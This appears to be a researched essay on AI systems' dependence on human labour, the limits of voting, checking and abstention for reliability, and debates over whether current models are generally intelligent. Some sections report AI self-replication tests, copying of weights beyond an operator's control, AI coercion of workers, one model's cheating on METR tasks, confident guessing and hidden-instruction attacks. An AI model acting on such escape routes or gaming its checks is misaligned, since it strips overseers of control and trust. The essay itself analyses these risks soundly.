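How long an AI system could run without people depends on which kind of human work stopped. A data centre that loses its electricity supply shuts down once its batteries and generator fuel run out. If every chip factory closed, users might not notice for months.

| To run for | A leading model needs | Which depends on |
|---|---|---|
| An hour | Servers, electricity, cooling and a network | Power stations, grids and the people operating them |
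| A year | Repairs, spare parts and fuel | Technicians, equipment makers and deliveries |
| A decade | New chips, memory and power equipment | Chip factories, toolmakers, mines and their workers |

### Electricity and cooling

Running a trained model takes chips with enough memory to hold its weights. The largest version of Llama 3, whose weights Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes. One copy therefore needs at least eleven of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each and fit in two ordinary AI servers. Companies need far more chips because they serve millions of users at once and train new models.

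The largest AI data centres can use as much electricity as a city. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the computing equipment at Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee ranked second at about 946 megawatts, although Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) describes it as the world's largest by computing capacity.

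Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which the site has to remove. Epoch AI (2026) expects one $58 billion site to have enough power for 1.5 gigawatts of computing equipment but fixed cooling for only about 1.39 gigawatts, so it would need mobile coolers to run everything. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built the model, reports that training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because of the midday heat. It also reports that power use jumped or fell by tens of megawatts when thousands of chips started or stopped work together, which strained the grid.

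Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that operators of the largest proposed campuses plan to build and run their own off-grid power supplies. This would protect the campuses from a regional blackout, but they would still need people to maintain the equipment and, if it runs on gas, to supply the fuel.

### Repairs and spare parts

Over a year, the main problem is hardware failure. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, the type of chip that runs most AI systems. In 54 days, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults accounted for about 78% of these interruptions. All the chips had to work in step, so a single failure could force the whole job to restart from its last saved state.

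Software handled most of the restarts, and Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times. But failures become more frequent as the number of chips grows. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. Restarting it would take up to 10 of those minutes, leaving only 44% of the time for training. They propose dividing the chips into groups that each train a full copy of the model, so that only the group with the fault has to restart. This cuts the delay to 3 minutes and raises useful training time to 80%.

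People still have to deal with some faults. In a run on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven machines. Finding the causes took several hours to several days, because a chip that silently gives wrong answers is much harder to identify than one that stops.

Automatic recovery also uses up working hardware, because software can move a job off a broken chip but can't repair the chip. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, projected that larger systems would need 5–20% more GPUs than the work requires. If nobody repaired or replaced failed GPUs, the number of spares would shrink every month.

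### How quickly a fleet would shrink

Suppose an operator received no new chips and each year lost a fraction f of those it had left. After t years, the share still working would be

share remaining = (1 − f)ᵗ

The fleet would halve when this share reached 0.5, which happens after

halving time = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − f)

Meta's figures suggest that f is roughly 9% a year. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions, and faults in the GPUs' main memory caused another 72, for a total of 220 failures among about 16,000 chips in 54 days. (The percentages Meta prints beside these counts imply 126 faulty GPUs instead of 148, which would make the rate about 8%.) At 9% a year, the fleet would halve in about 7.3 years, and an operator that began with 20% more chips than it needed would use up the surplus in about two years.

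Other evidence gives very different rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the manufacturer. By contrast, Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, cites the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019. More than 95% of the GPUs in its best-cooled section survived for three years.

| Evidence | Loss per year | Time to halve | Left after ten years |
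|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, best-cooled GPUs | 1.7% | 41 years | 84% |
| Llama 3 training | 9% | 7.3 years | 39% |
| IBM, 2% a month | 22% | 2.9 years | 9% |
| IBM, 5% a month | 46% | 1.1 years | 0.2% |

Meta's and IBM's figures probably overstate permanent losses, because an interruption can happen without a chip failing permanently, and one faulty chip can cause several interruptions. IBM's figure also includes hardware that people could repair. The Titan row understates losses because it is based on the assumption that old chips fail no faster than new ones. After six years, survival in some positions of the same section had fallen to little more than 60%, when a steady loss of 1.7% a year would have left 90%. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* reports that Titan's GPUs went through three rounds of rework and that their reliability depended on how well they shed heat. Human maintenance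 therefore contributed to the GPUs' long lifetimes.

The formula also treats chips as if they failed one at a time, but thousands of them share a cooling system, a power supply and network switches, and a failure in any of these could stop them all while every chip still worked. However, a fleet that has lost half its chips can still run half as many copies of a model, or more if the operator switches to a smaller model. A halving time is therefore a poor estimate of when the last copy would stop.

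### New chips and the people who make them

Companies usually replace AI chips before most of them wear out, often for economic reasons. Goedecke cites a newer Nvidia chip that supposedly does five times the work of an older one for twice the electricity, so running the old one wastes scarce power. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* describes six years as the emerging standard for the chips' useful life in company accounts. An operator on that schedule would replace its fleet at least once in a decade, but could keep the old chips running if new ones stopped arriving.

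A few companies make the essential parts of AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, controls about 90% of the world's production of the most advanced chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies them with data quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* reports that all three major suppliers of this memory had effectively sold out, and that customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix.

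The industry could relieve some of the shortages more easily than others. The four AI chip designers that Epoch AI tracked used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafers (the silicon discs that become chips) in 2024 and 2025, so factories could divert capacity from phones and computers. AI already uses nearly all high-bandwidth memory, which leaves much less to divert.

Chip production depends on thousands of workers who know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings a particular machine needs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee suggests that if every employee of the semiconductor industry disappeared but the factories and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI systems on what these workers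 know, and that more capable systems could rediscover it by experiment.

### Self-sufficiency as a milestone

An AI system could match people at every kind of office work and still depend on them to repair its power supply. Cotra therefore proposes a separate milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, which includes the AI systems and all the robots, factories, mines and power stations that support them. Her test is whether the systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. To pass, the population must be able to grow as well as repair itself.

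Cotra prefers this milestone to "artificial general intelligence" mainly because it is harder to water down. People can disagree for years about whether a model performs "virtually all cognitive tasks", but they can picture an unattended power station and ask who would fix it. The milestone also bears on whether AI systems could deliberately kill everyone, because systems that did so before they were self-sufficient would soon stop working too. That argument applies only to a system with a competent plan, so it offers no protection from one that ignored the consequences or misjudged its own readiness.

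Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI systems could run power stations but people still ran all of them, the systems might not be able to take over in time. Cotra counts this dependence on deployment as an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate within a couple of years of being able to. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* also holds that technology has economic effects only when people adopt it, but argues that adoption across an economy takes decades. The two positions are compatible if the AI industry automates much faster than other industries. However, it buys metals, fuel, machinery and transport from those industries, so it could not become self-sufficient alone.

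This disagreement about speed leads to very different forecasts. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening, with a median estimate of 50 years. Both forecasts are personal judgements that depend heavily on assumptions about robots.

### What robots can do

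Manufacturers already build thousands of humanoid robots, perhaps tens of thousands, but Cotra and Lee agree that they are not very useful yet. Cotra thinks their software is the main limitation. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful, as it did for self-driving cars. Lee sees their bodies as a bigger limitation than Cotra does. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up a fragile object requires exactly the right force, and human hands have far better touch sensors and finer control than robot hands. Engineers may find substitutes, as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for the limits of cameras.

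Maintenance work is especially demanding because the robots need maintenance too. If a factory makes a fixed number of robots a year, the fleet eventually settles at

working robots = robots made per year × working life in years

Building ten million robots a year would sustain a fleet of 100 million if each lasted ten years, but only about 190,000 if each wore out in a week and nobody repaired it. A demonstration of a robot replacing a server part would therefore be weak evidence of self-sufficiency unless the robot could keep working for a long time at a reasonable cost.

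Production would also take time to grow. If manufacturers made 10,000 robots this year and doubled their output annually, they would pass a total of 20 million in the eleventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth, assuming none wore out. For Cotra's forecast to hold, either fewer robots would have to be enough or production would have to grow faster. She also thinks very advanced AI might invent tiny self-replicating machines and skip humanoid robots. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

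Specialised robots can do much of the work sooner than humanoids can. A factory robot bolted to the floor may do 90% of a job more cheaply than a humanoid, while a person brings the parts and repairs the machine. Lee expects this to leave people with a small share of the work in many places, such as a mine in Chile or a telephone pole with a broken cable. Automating 99% of the labour would then greatly reduce the number of workers, but the system would still need some.

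Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Nobody appears to have counted them, and Cotra would like researchers to map what people and machines do at each stage of production. A fall to a few thousand would matter even if the number never reached zero, because a few thousand people are much easier to bribe or coerce.

### Tests of replication skills

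A model could escape its operator's control by copying itself to other people's computers, long before it could build a chip. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some of the skills this would require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of its 20 tests, which concern obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and keeping access. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

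AISI ran the tests on simplified tasks in controlled settings. Models did best at the early stages and struggled to install copies and keep them running. A real attempt would also have to complete every stage in sequence, undetected. An attempt with four stages and a 60% chance of success at each would succeed only 13% of the time, before counting the risk of detection. AISI judged the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

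A model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but AISI doesn't claim that passing them all would prove it could. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to replicate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying there was "not yet evidence" of models attempting it spontaneously. These results are more than a year old, so they probably understate what current models can do.

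The ability to copy itself also doesn't make an AI system self-sufficient. A copy on a rented server has escaped one company's control, but it still depends on the server's owner to pay for electricity and replace broken parts.

### Whether dependence gives people a hold over AI

Because AI systems can't run without people, people can stop them, at least when a model's weights exist only in its developer's data centre. The developer can cut off the model's tools, stop its servers or disconnect the power, and the model has nowhere else to run. OpenAI used this kind of control when it shut down its training service in July 2026. But the company could act only after it noticed what its agents had done, and stopping a system doesn't undo the damage.

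Publishing a model's weights removes much of this control, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy and the developer cannot recall it. AISI found that users can cheaply undo a published model's training to refuse harmful requests and can disable any separate monitoring software. The scarcity of new chips offers little protection, because a model that took thousands of chips to train may run on a dozen.

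A closed model also becomes harder to shut down if someone, or the model itself, can copy its weights to rented or stolen computing. The owners of the computers can shut down the copies they find, but one surviving copy may be enough to make more. Suppose that 20 companies each unknowingly host a copy, and each has an independent 95% chance of finding and removing it. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Governments could order the companies to search together, or cut off power to suspect sites, so people collectively would have a means of control that no single company has. But they would have to agree to use it, and doing so might interrupt many legitimate services.

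The tens of millions of people who sustain AI have little control over any particular system. A miner who digs up quartz can't tell which model will run on the finished chip. A technician may repair a server without knowing what it runs, and an AI system with money could pay for such work through ordinary contracts. Cotra notes that AI systems could manipulate or coerce people into providing what they need, and might even hold power over the world while people still did essential physical tasks. Lee can imagine a society in which a model makes the decisions and directs people through cameras and earpieces to carry them out, at least a decade before robots could replace them. He doubts that people would accept it. Refusing would work only if enough people did it together and the system couldn't find replacements.

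Society can also become dependent on AI. AISI reports that agents increasingly work within critical infrastructure and handle transfers of valuable assets. It also found spikes in negative posts in an online community for users of an AI companion app during outages, with some users describing withdrawal symptoms. Neither finding shows that society couldn't cope without AI, but each makes switching it off more costly. An operator that weighs only expected costs should stop a suspect system when

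probability of harm > cost of stopping / cost of the harm

If an AI system could cause $10 billion of harm and shutting it down would cost $50 million, the operator should shut it down once the risk of that harm exceeds 0.5%. If businesses come to rely on the system so heavily that an outage costs $1 billion, then by the same reasoning the operator should wait until the risk exceeds 10%.

In another essay, Cotra describes a much later stage in which every country relies entirely on an automated military, so a government that switched off its systems would be defenceless against any country that didn't. Operators of today's less critical systems can make them easier to stop by maintaining another way to do the work, such as older software and staff who still know how to process payments without an agent. They also need to practise switching to it, because a backup that nobody has used for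 years may fail.

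## Whether voting, checking and abstaining can supply reliability

Engineers often build reliable equipment from unreliable parts. If a server has two power supplies that fail independently, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given month, the chance that both fail that month is 0.01%. But if both run off the same circuit, one blown fuse stops them both.

People try to make AI systems more reliable by taking the majority answer from several attempts, checking the result with software or another model, or letting the system decline tasks it would probably get wrong. Voting requires mistakes that differ between attempts, checking requires a test that catches mistakes, and abstaining requires a system that can predict which tasks it is likely to get wrong.

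### When a majority beats its members

Suppose a system has an 80% chance of solving any task and its attempts are independent. With five attempts, the majority is right if at least three succeed:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 94.2%

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways in which exactly three or exactly four attempts can succeed. If a system with the same average instead always fails the same tasks, as System A did, voting leaves its accuracy at 80%, however many attempts it makes. Voting can even reduce accuracy. If a system gets a task right 40% of the time, the majority of five attempts is right only 31.7% of the time.

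*Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of tasks on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Voting can work with less accurate voters when a task has many possible answers, because the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

### How often models make the same mistake

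Attempts by a single model often go wrong in the same way. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from open models, including two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning. On science questions with four options, two wrong answers to the same question from the smaller Qwen3 model matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it. Random wrong choices would match 33% of the time.

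Reasoning also made the Qwen3 models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half their attempts succeeded fell from 37% to 14%, leaving fewer problems on which voting would tend to fail. On one set of mathematics problems, taking the most common of eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors, both for models that reasoned first and for models that didn't. Weighting answers by confidence did not reliably beat an unweighted vote in any of 280 comparisons.

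Using models from different companies should help, but their mistakes overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, and more accurate models shared more of their mistakes.

Statisticians express this overlap as a number of effective votes:

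effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one model's mistakes don't help predict another's and 1 if the models always fail together. The result never exceeds 1/ρ, however many voters are added.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two answers to a prompt was better, across two sets of comparisons.

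| Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 | 71.8% (best) | 72.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% (average) | 93.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.60 | 1.4 | 71% (average) | 68.0% |

Three independent judges, each with 92% accuracy, would have reached a correct majority 98.2% of the time. Kohli's result probably overstates the problem, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people chose. People disagreed on many items, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

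Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent but not necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, which doubled its effective votes to 3.8. On RewardBench, the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, below the 93.3% of the three strong models alone. A wrong majority can also outvote a model that is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

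The strongest evidence for mixed panels comes from competition mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) collected 12 answers from one Qwen3 model to each of 30 problems from AIME 2024. The model's most common answer was right on 36.7% of problems. Choosing the answer favoured by four models from different companies raised this to 56.7%, the highest score possible when choosing among those 12 answers. Wrong numerical answers vary widely, and the four models never all agreed on the same wrong one, but they did on 3% of questions in a graduate science test and 14.3% in a broad knowledge test with ten options per question. On the science test, the panel's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

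Voting also takes more computing, with five attempts using about five times as much as one. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares voting with letting one agent think for longer using the same total amount of computing. In its mathematical model, voting with enough attempts does better only if the attempts share fewer failures than one agent would still have after thinking for as long as is useful.

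### A million steps without a mistake

Voting works best when each vote covers a very small decision. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a system called MAKER to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. An agent that got each move right 99.9% of the time would almost certainly make a mistake within the first 10,000.

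MAKER gave every move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each copy received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system kept asking new copies until one answer led every other by three votes. It threw away any response that was very long or broke the required format, because such responses were wrong more often and their errors tended to be correlated.

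If p is the chance that a vote is right and k is the required lead, then in the worst case, where every wrong vote backs the same wrong move,

chance of choosing the right move = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote had a 99% chance of being correct, requiring a lead of three votes would give a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and requiring a lead of four would give about 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer would need a lead only one or two votes larger. MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake.

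The task suited this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so no agent had to plan. Every step had one right answer that depended only on the current position, and software could tell whether two votes matched. Because the researchers knew the right moves, they could measure error rates beforehand and use them to choose the model and the lead an answer needed to win the vote. In a trial of 10,000 steps, two separate runs never got the same step wrong. An individual wrong vote also did no damage, since the system moved a disk only after the vote was over.

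Most long projects lack several of these features. The researchers do not settle how to divide an ordinary task into such small steps, or whether every important task can be divided that way. A single step that the model usually gets wrong would ruin the result, because voting would select the mistake. MAKER is strong evidence that unreliable agents can carry out a known procedure for a very long time, but it provides little evidence about whether they could devise one.

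### When checking is easier than producing

Finding the two factors of 8,051 takes many trial divisions, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. When answers are this easy to check, a system can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. If it solves a problem on 20% of independent attempts, there is a 98.8% chance that at least one of 20 attempts is right, and a perfect checker will find it. The user's success rate then equals pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. Voting might well fail on the same 20 attempts, because most of them are wrong.

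Proof-checking software is a nearly perfect checker for mathematics because it compares every step with fixed rules. With it, other mathematicians could confirm the Jacobian counterexample without trusting the model that found it. Someone still has to write the claim in the software's language and make sure the formal version means what mathematicians intended.

Software tests are less strict, because a wrong program can pass them. If a system is right with probability p, and a test accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, then

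share of accepted answers that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a test accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If 20% of the attempts are right, 83% of the accepted answers are right, but if only 1% of the attempts are right, this falls to 17%. The same test can be trustworthy on easy tasks and misleading on hard ones. More attempts don't raise the share of accepted answers that are right, because they also produce more wrong answers that pass. Training or searching against a test makes this worse if the process favours whatever the test accepts, right or wrong, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks showed.

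Good tests also take people time to write. Having another model do the checking takes less of their time, but that model may share the first one's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. In Liu's tests on 674 olympiad problems, a model that scored its own answers picked a right one 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.4% for taking its most common answer.

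### Good at solving, worse at grading

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can judge reasoning when the final answer gives no clue. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the argument without changing the answer. In some they removed or shuffled steps, in some they replaced the argument with a circular one, and in others they deleted a necessary fact from the question.

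All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems but often gave the flawed solutions full marks. OpenAI's o1 noticed only 25.2% of the flawed solutions and GPT-5 noticed 51.6%. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83.4%. The 195 people in the study solved 80.8% of their problems and noticed 74.5% of the flawed solutions.

People worked on an easier set of problems, so these figures don't show that they are better graders than the leading models. But the gap between solving and grading was smaller for people, at about 6 percentage points, than for any model, at 11 or more. Some of the flaws are also debatable, because a reader can often fill in a missing step. People did little better than chance on solutions with that kind of flaw.

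Models seem to miss the flaws partly because they solve the problem themselves and approve any solution that reaches the same answer. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to one circular argument after attributing to it an equation that the argument did not contain. When Sun and colleagues replaced the internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one in four open models, the models' verdicts reversed in a substantial share of cases.

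Checking an answer by solving the problem again does little harm if the user needs only the answer and the model can find it independently. It matters much more when the user needs the argument itself, as in research, or when the problem is too hard for the model to solve. It is also not a separate safeguard, because the model can make the same mistake twice.

### Why models guess

When neither voting nor checking can fix a likely mistake, a system can still avoid it by declining to answer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts a system as behaving reliably when it notices that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or asks a person. Models often guess instead. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates,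 all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the way developers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 6 of the 30 right and scores 76, so it ranks higher despite making 24 mistakes. Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards has the same flaw. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that such training often makes models' confidence less accurate, and proposes adding a Brier score to the reward.

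A penalty for mistakes can remove the incentive to guess. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence t, a benchmark can give one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and subtract t/(1 − t) for a mistake. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. Under this rule, the cautious model in the example still scores 70, while the guesser scores 76 − (24 × 3) = 4.

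### Whether models know when to abstain

Models do not always respond to an announced penalty for mistakes. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models that the penalty for a mistake would be between 1 and 100 points. They almost never abstained, even though a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites later tests by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models did abstain more as the confidence threshold for answering rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

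Models may also respond to a prompt's wording instead of the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models at a threshold of 0.75. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The effect of a prompt also depends on the model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B was given the prompt used for GPT-4o and abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%.

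Ordinary software can apply the threshold instead, but it needs a good estimate of p for each answer. On customer-service tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents' confidence was no better than a random number at distinguishing their successes from their failures. Such an agent with a 70% success rate could decline half its tasks and still get 30% of the rest wrong.

Adjusting a model's confidence against questions with known answers can help, but the adjustment may not work on other questions. When Moon adjusted confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied the adjustment to another, the software scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than offering the models "I abstain" as a reply. Models also make some mistakes with high confidence. Even a 95% threshold would have let through the first wrong moves of Bhatia's sliding-tile model.

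Disagreement between voters is another possible signal of error. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, compared with 72.0% overall. A company that accepted only unanimous verdicts would avoid many mistakes, but 9% of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong, and people would have to handle the other 681 items. That human work is the main drawback of abstaining. A system that abstains on every item makes no mistakes, so any claim of reliability has to include the abstention rate.

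### Irreversible actions, open questions and attackers

Long tasks often require actions that reveal what to do next, and *The Hot Mess of AI* notes that combining attempts may be impractical when those actions are irreversible. For example, five copies of an agent can vote on whether to send an email, but they can't each send it to see what happens. Rehearsing on a copy of a database can help, because agents can test and vote before making the real change, but no such copy exists of a customer or a market.

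Abstaining is better suited to irreversible actions, but an agent may need to be very confident before it acts. If a mistake does c times as much harm as a success does good, acting is worthwhile only when the agent's confidence is above c/(1 + c). For a deletion that would do 999 times as much harm if wrong as good if right, the threshold is 99.9%. Confirming that an agent meets this standard would take about 3,000 similar cases in a row without a mistake, and few companies have that many cases to test.

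Voting, checking and abstaining are hard to apply to questions with no agreed answer. Five different business plans don't produce a majority, no test can establish which is right, and a model can't sensibly state the probability that its plan is correct. Models can vote on which plan is best, but if their judgements are correlated, the vote may only repeat one preference.

An attacker can defeat methods that work against accidental mistakes. If a web page contains a hidden instruction, all five voters may read it, and some attack strategies in Gray Swan's competition worked on models from several companies. An attacker can also look for a harmful program that passes the tests, or flood a cautious system with suspicious requests until it declines legitimate ones. Proof-checking software is harder to fool because it applies the same rules however persuasive the surrounding text is. But it protects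 only properties that someone has stated precisely, and no one has yet done that for a rule like "don't let a customer talk you into a bad deal."

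## Whether an unreliable system can be generally intelligent

Voting, checking and abstaining reduce an AI system's mistakes but don't eliminate them. Whether the remaining mistakes rule out general intelligence depends on how the term is defined. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, Nature, 2026) argues that such mistakes don't rule it out and that current language models already have it.

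### The case that models already qualify

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Johnson, in the University of California's account of the article, explains that this takes both breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. Chen and colleagues think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that it still helps to consider clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't, however well it calculates.

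They then rule out requirements that people would fail. Nobody is free of error or has mastered every field, so general intelligence can't require either. It also doesn't require a brain like ours or abilities beyond any person's.

Their last premise is that behaviour is the right evidence of intelligence. People judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without examining each other's brains. No single test is decisive, so Chen and colleagues describe three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation, expert work such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. They conclude that leading models have reached the expert tier. Johnson cites a March 2025 study of conversation in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual people for human.

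Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reproduces several of Chen and colleagues' answers to objections. On errors, they reply that people also have false memories, biases and perceptual illusions, and often assert them confidently. On agency, they accept that models don't form independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. On embodiment, they point to Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

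The answers on agency and embodiment fit poorly with the definition. Choosing a research question is a cognitive task that people do, so a system that only answers questions does not do everything the definition covers. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, similarly argues that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, then accuse critics of human-centred bias for including control of movement. The word "almost" in the definition leaves room to exclude such tasks, but deciding which ones to exclude requires a judgement.

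### What behaviour can show

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects on Daily Nous that behaviour can't define intelligence. He imagines a table that lists a good reply to every message anyone could type. A machine that looked up its replies in the table would pass any test of conversation, but only the people who wrote the table would be intelligent.

Nobody could build a table that stores a reply to every possible message. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of just 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin considers this irrelevant because his argument is about the concept of intelligence, and he is right that good output isn't the same as intelligence. But behaviour can still be evidence of intelligence, since a real system can't store every reply and needs some method for answering new messages.

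Maudlin adds that what we know about a system's origins is also evidence. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but not in a shop that might be selling convincing imitations. Vannacci (2026) takes this further in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, arguing that no explanation of human behaviour competes with intelligence, because nobody fully understands how the mind produces it. A language model's behaviour does have a competing explanation, because its builders know that it works by predicting tokens.

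However, "it predicts tokens" describes what the model does without explaining why it does it so well. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Even a full explanation wouldn't settle whether the model is intelligent, just as explaining every human decision in terms of cells and chemicals wouldn't show that people aren't intelligent.

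Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. For example, pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even ones they have never seen, without any capacity for flexible reasoning. The paper also cites a study in which language models and people often gave news outlets the same reliability ratings. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, but the models still gave confident verdicts.

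The news study is stronger evidence than the pigeons, because it found a difference in behaviour that agreement on the final ratings had hidden. Chen and colleagues could still accept it as a reason for broader tests, which would fit their approach. The deeper disagreement is over the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that the term originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar conditions, and accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening it. If robustness is part of the definition, a brittle system cannot be AGI.

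### Human tests and bought skill

In The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questions what tests of AI systems measure. She points out that exams written for people rest on hidden assumptions, such as that nobody taking them has memorised large parts of the internet. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. People who have one skill often have similar skills, so an exam can predict how they will do on tasks it doesn't include. The same may not be true of AI systems, because they fail in different ways than people do.

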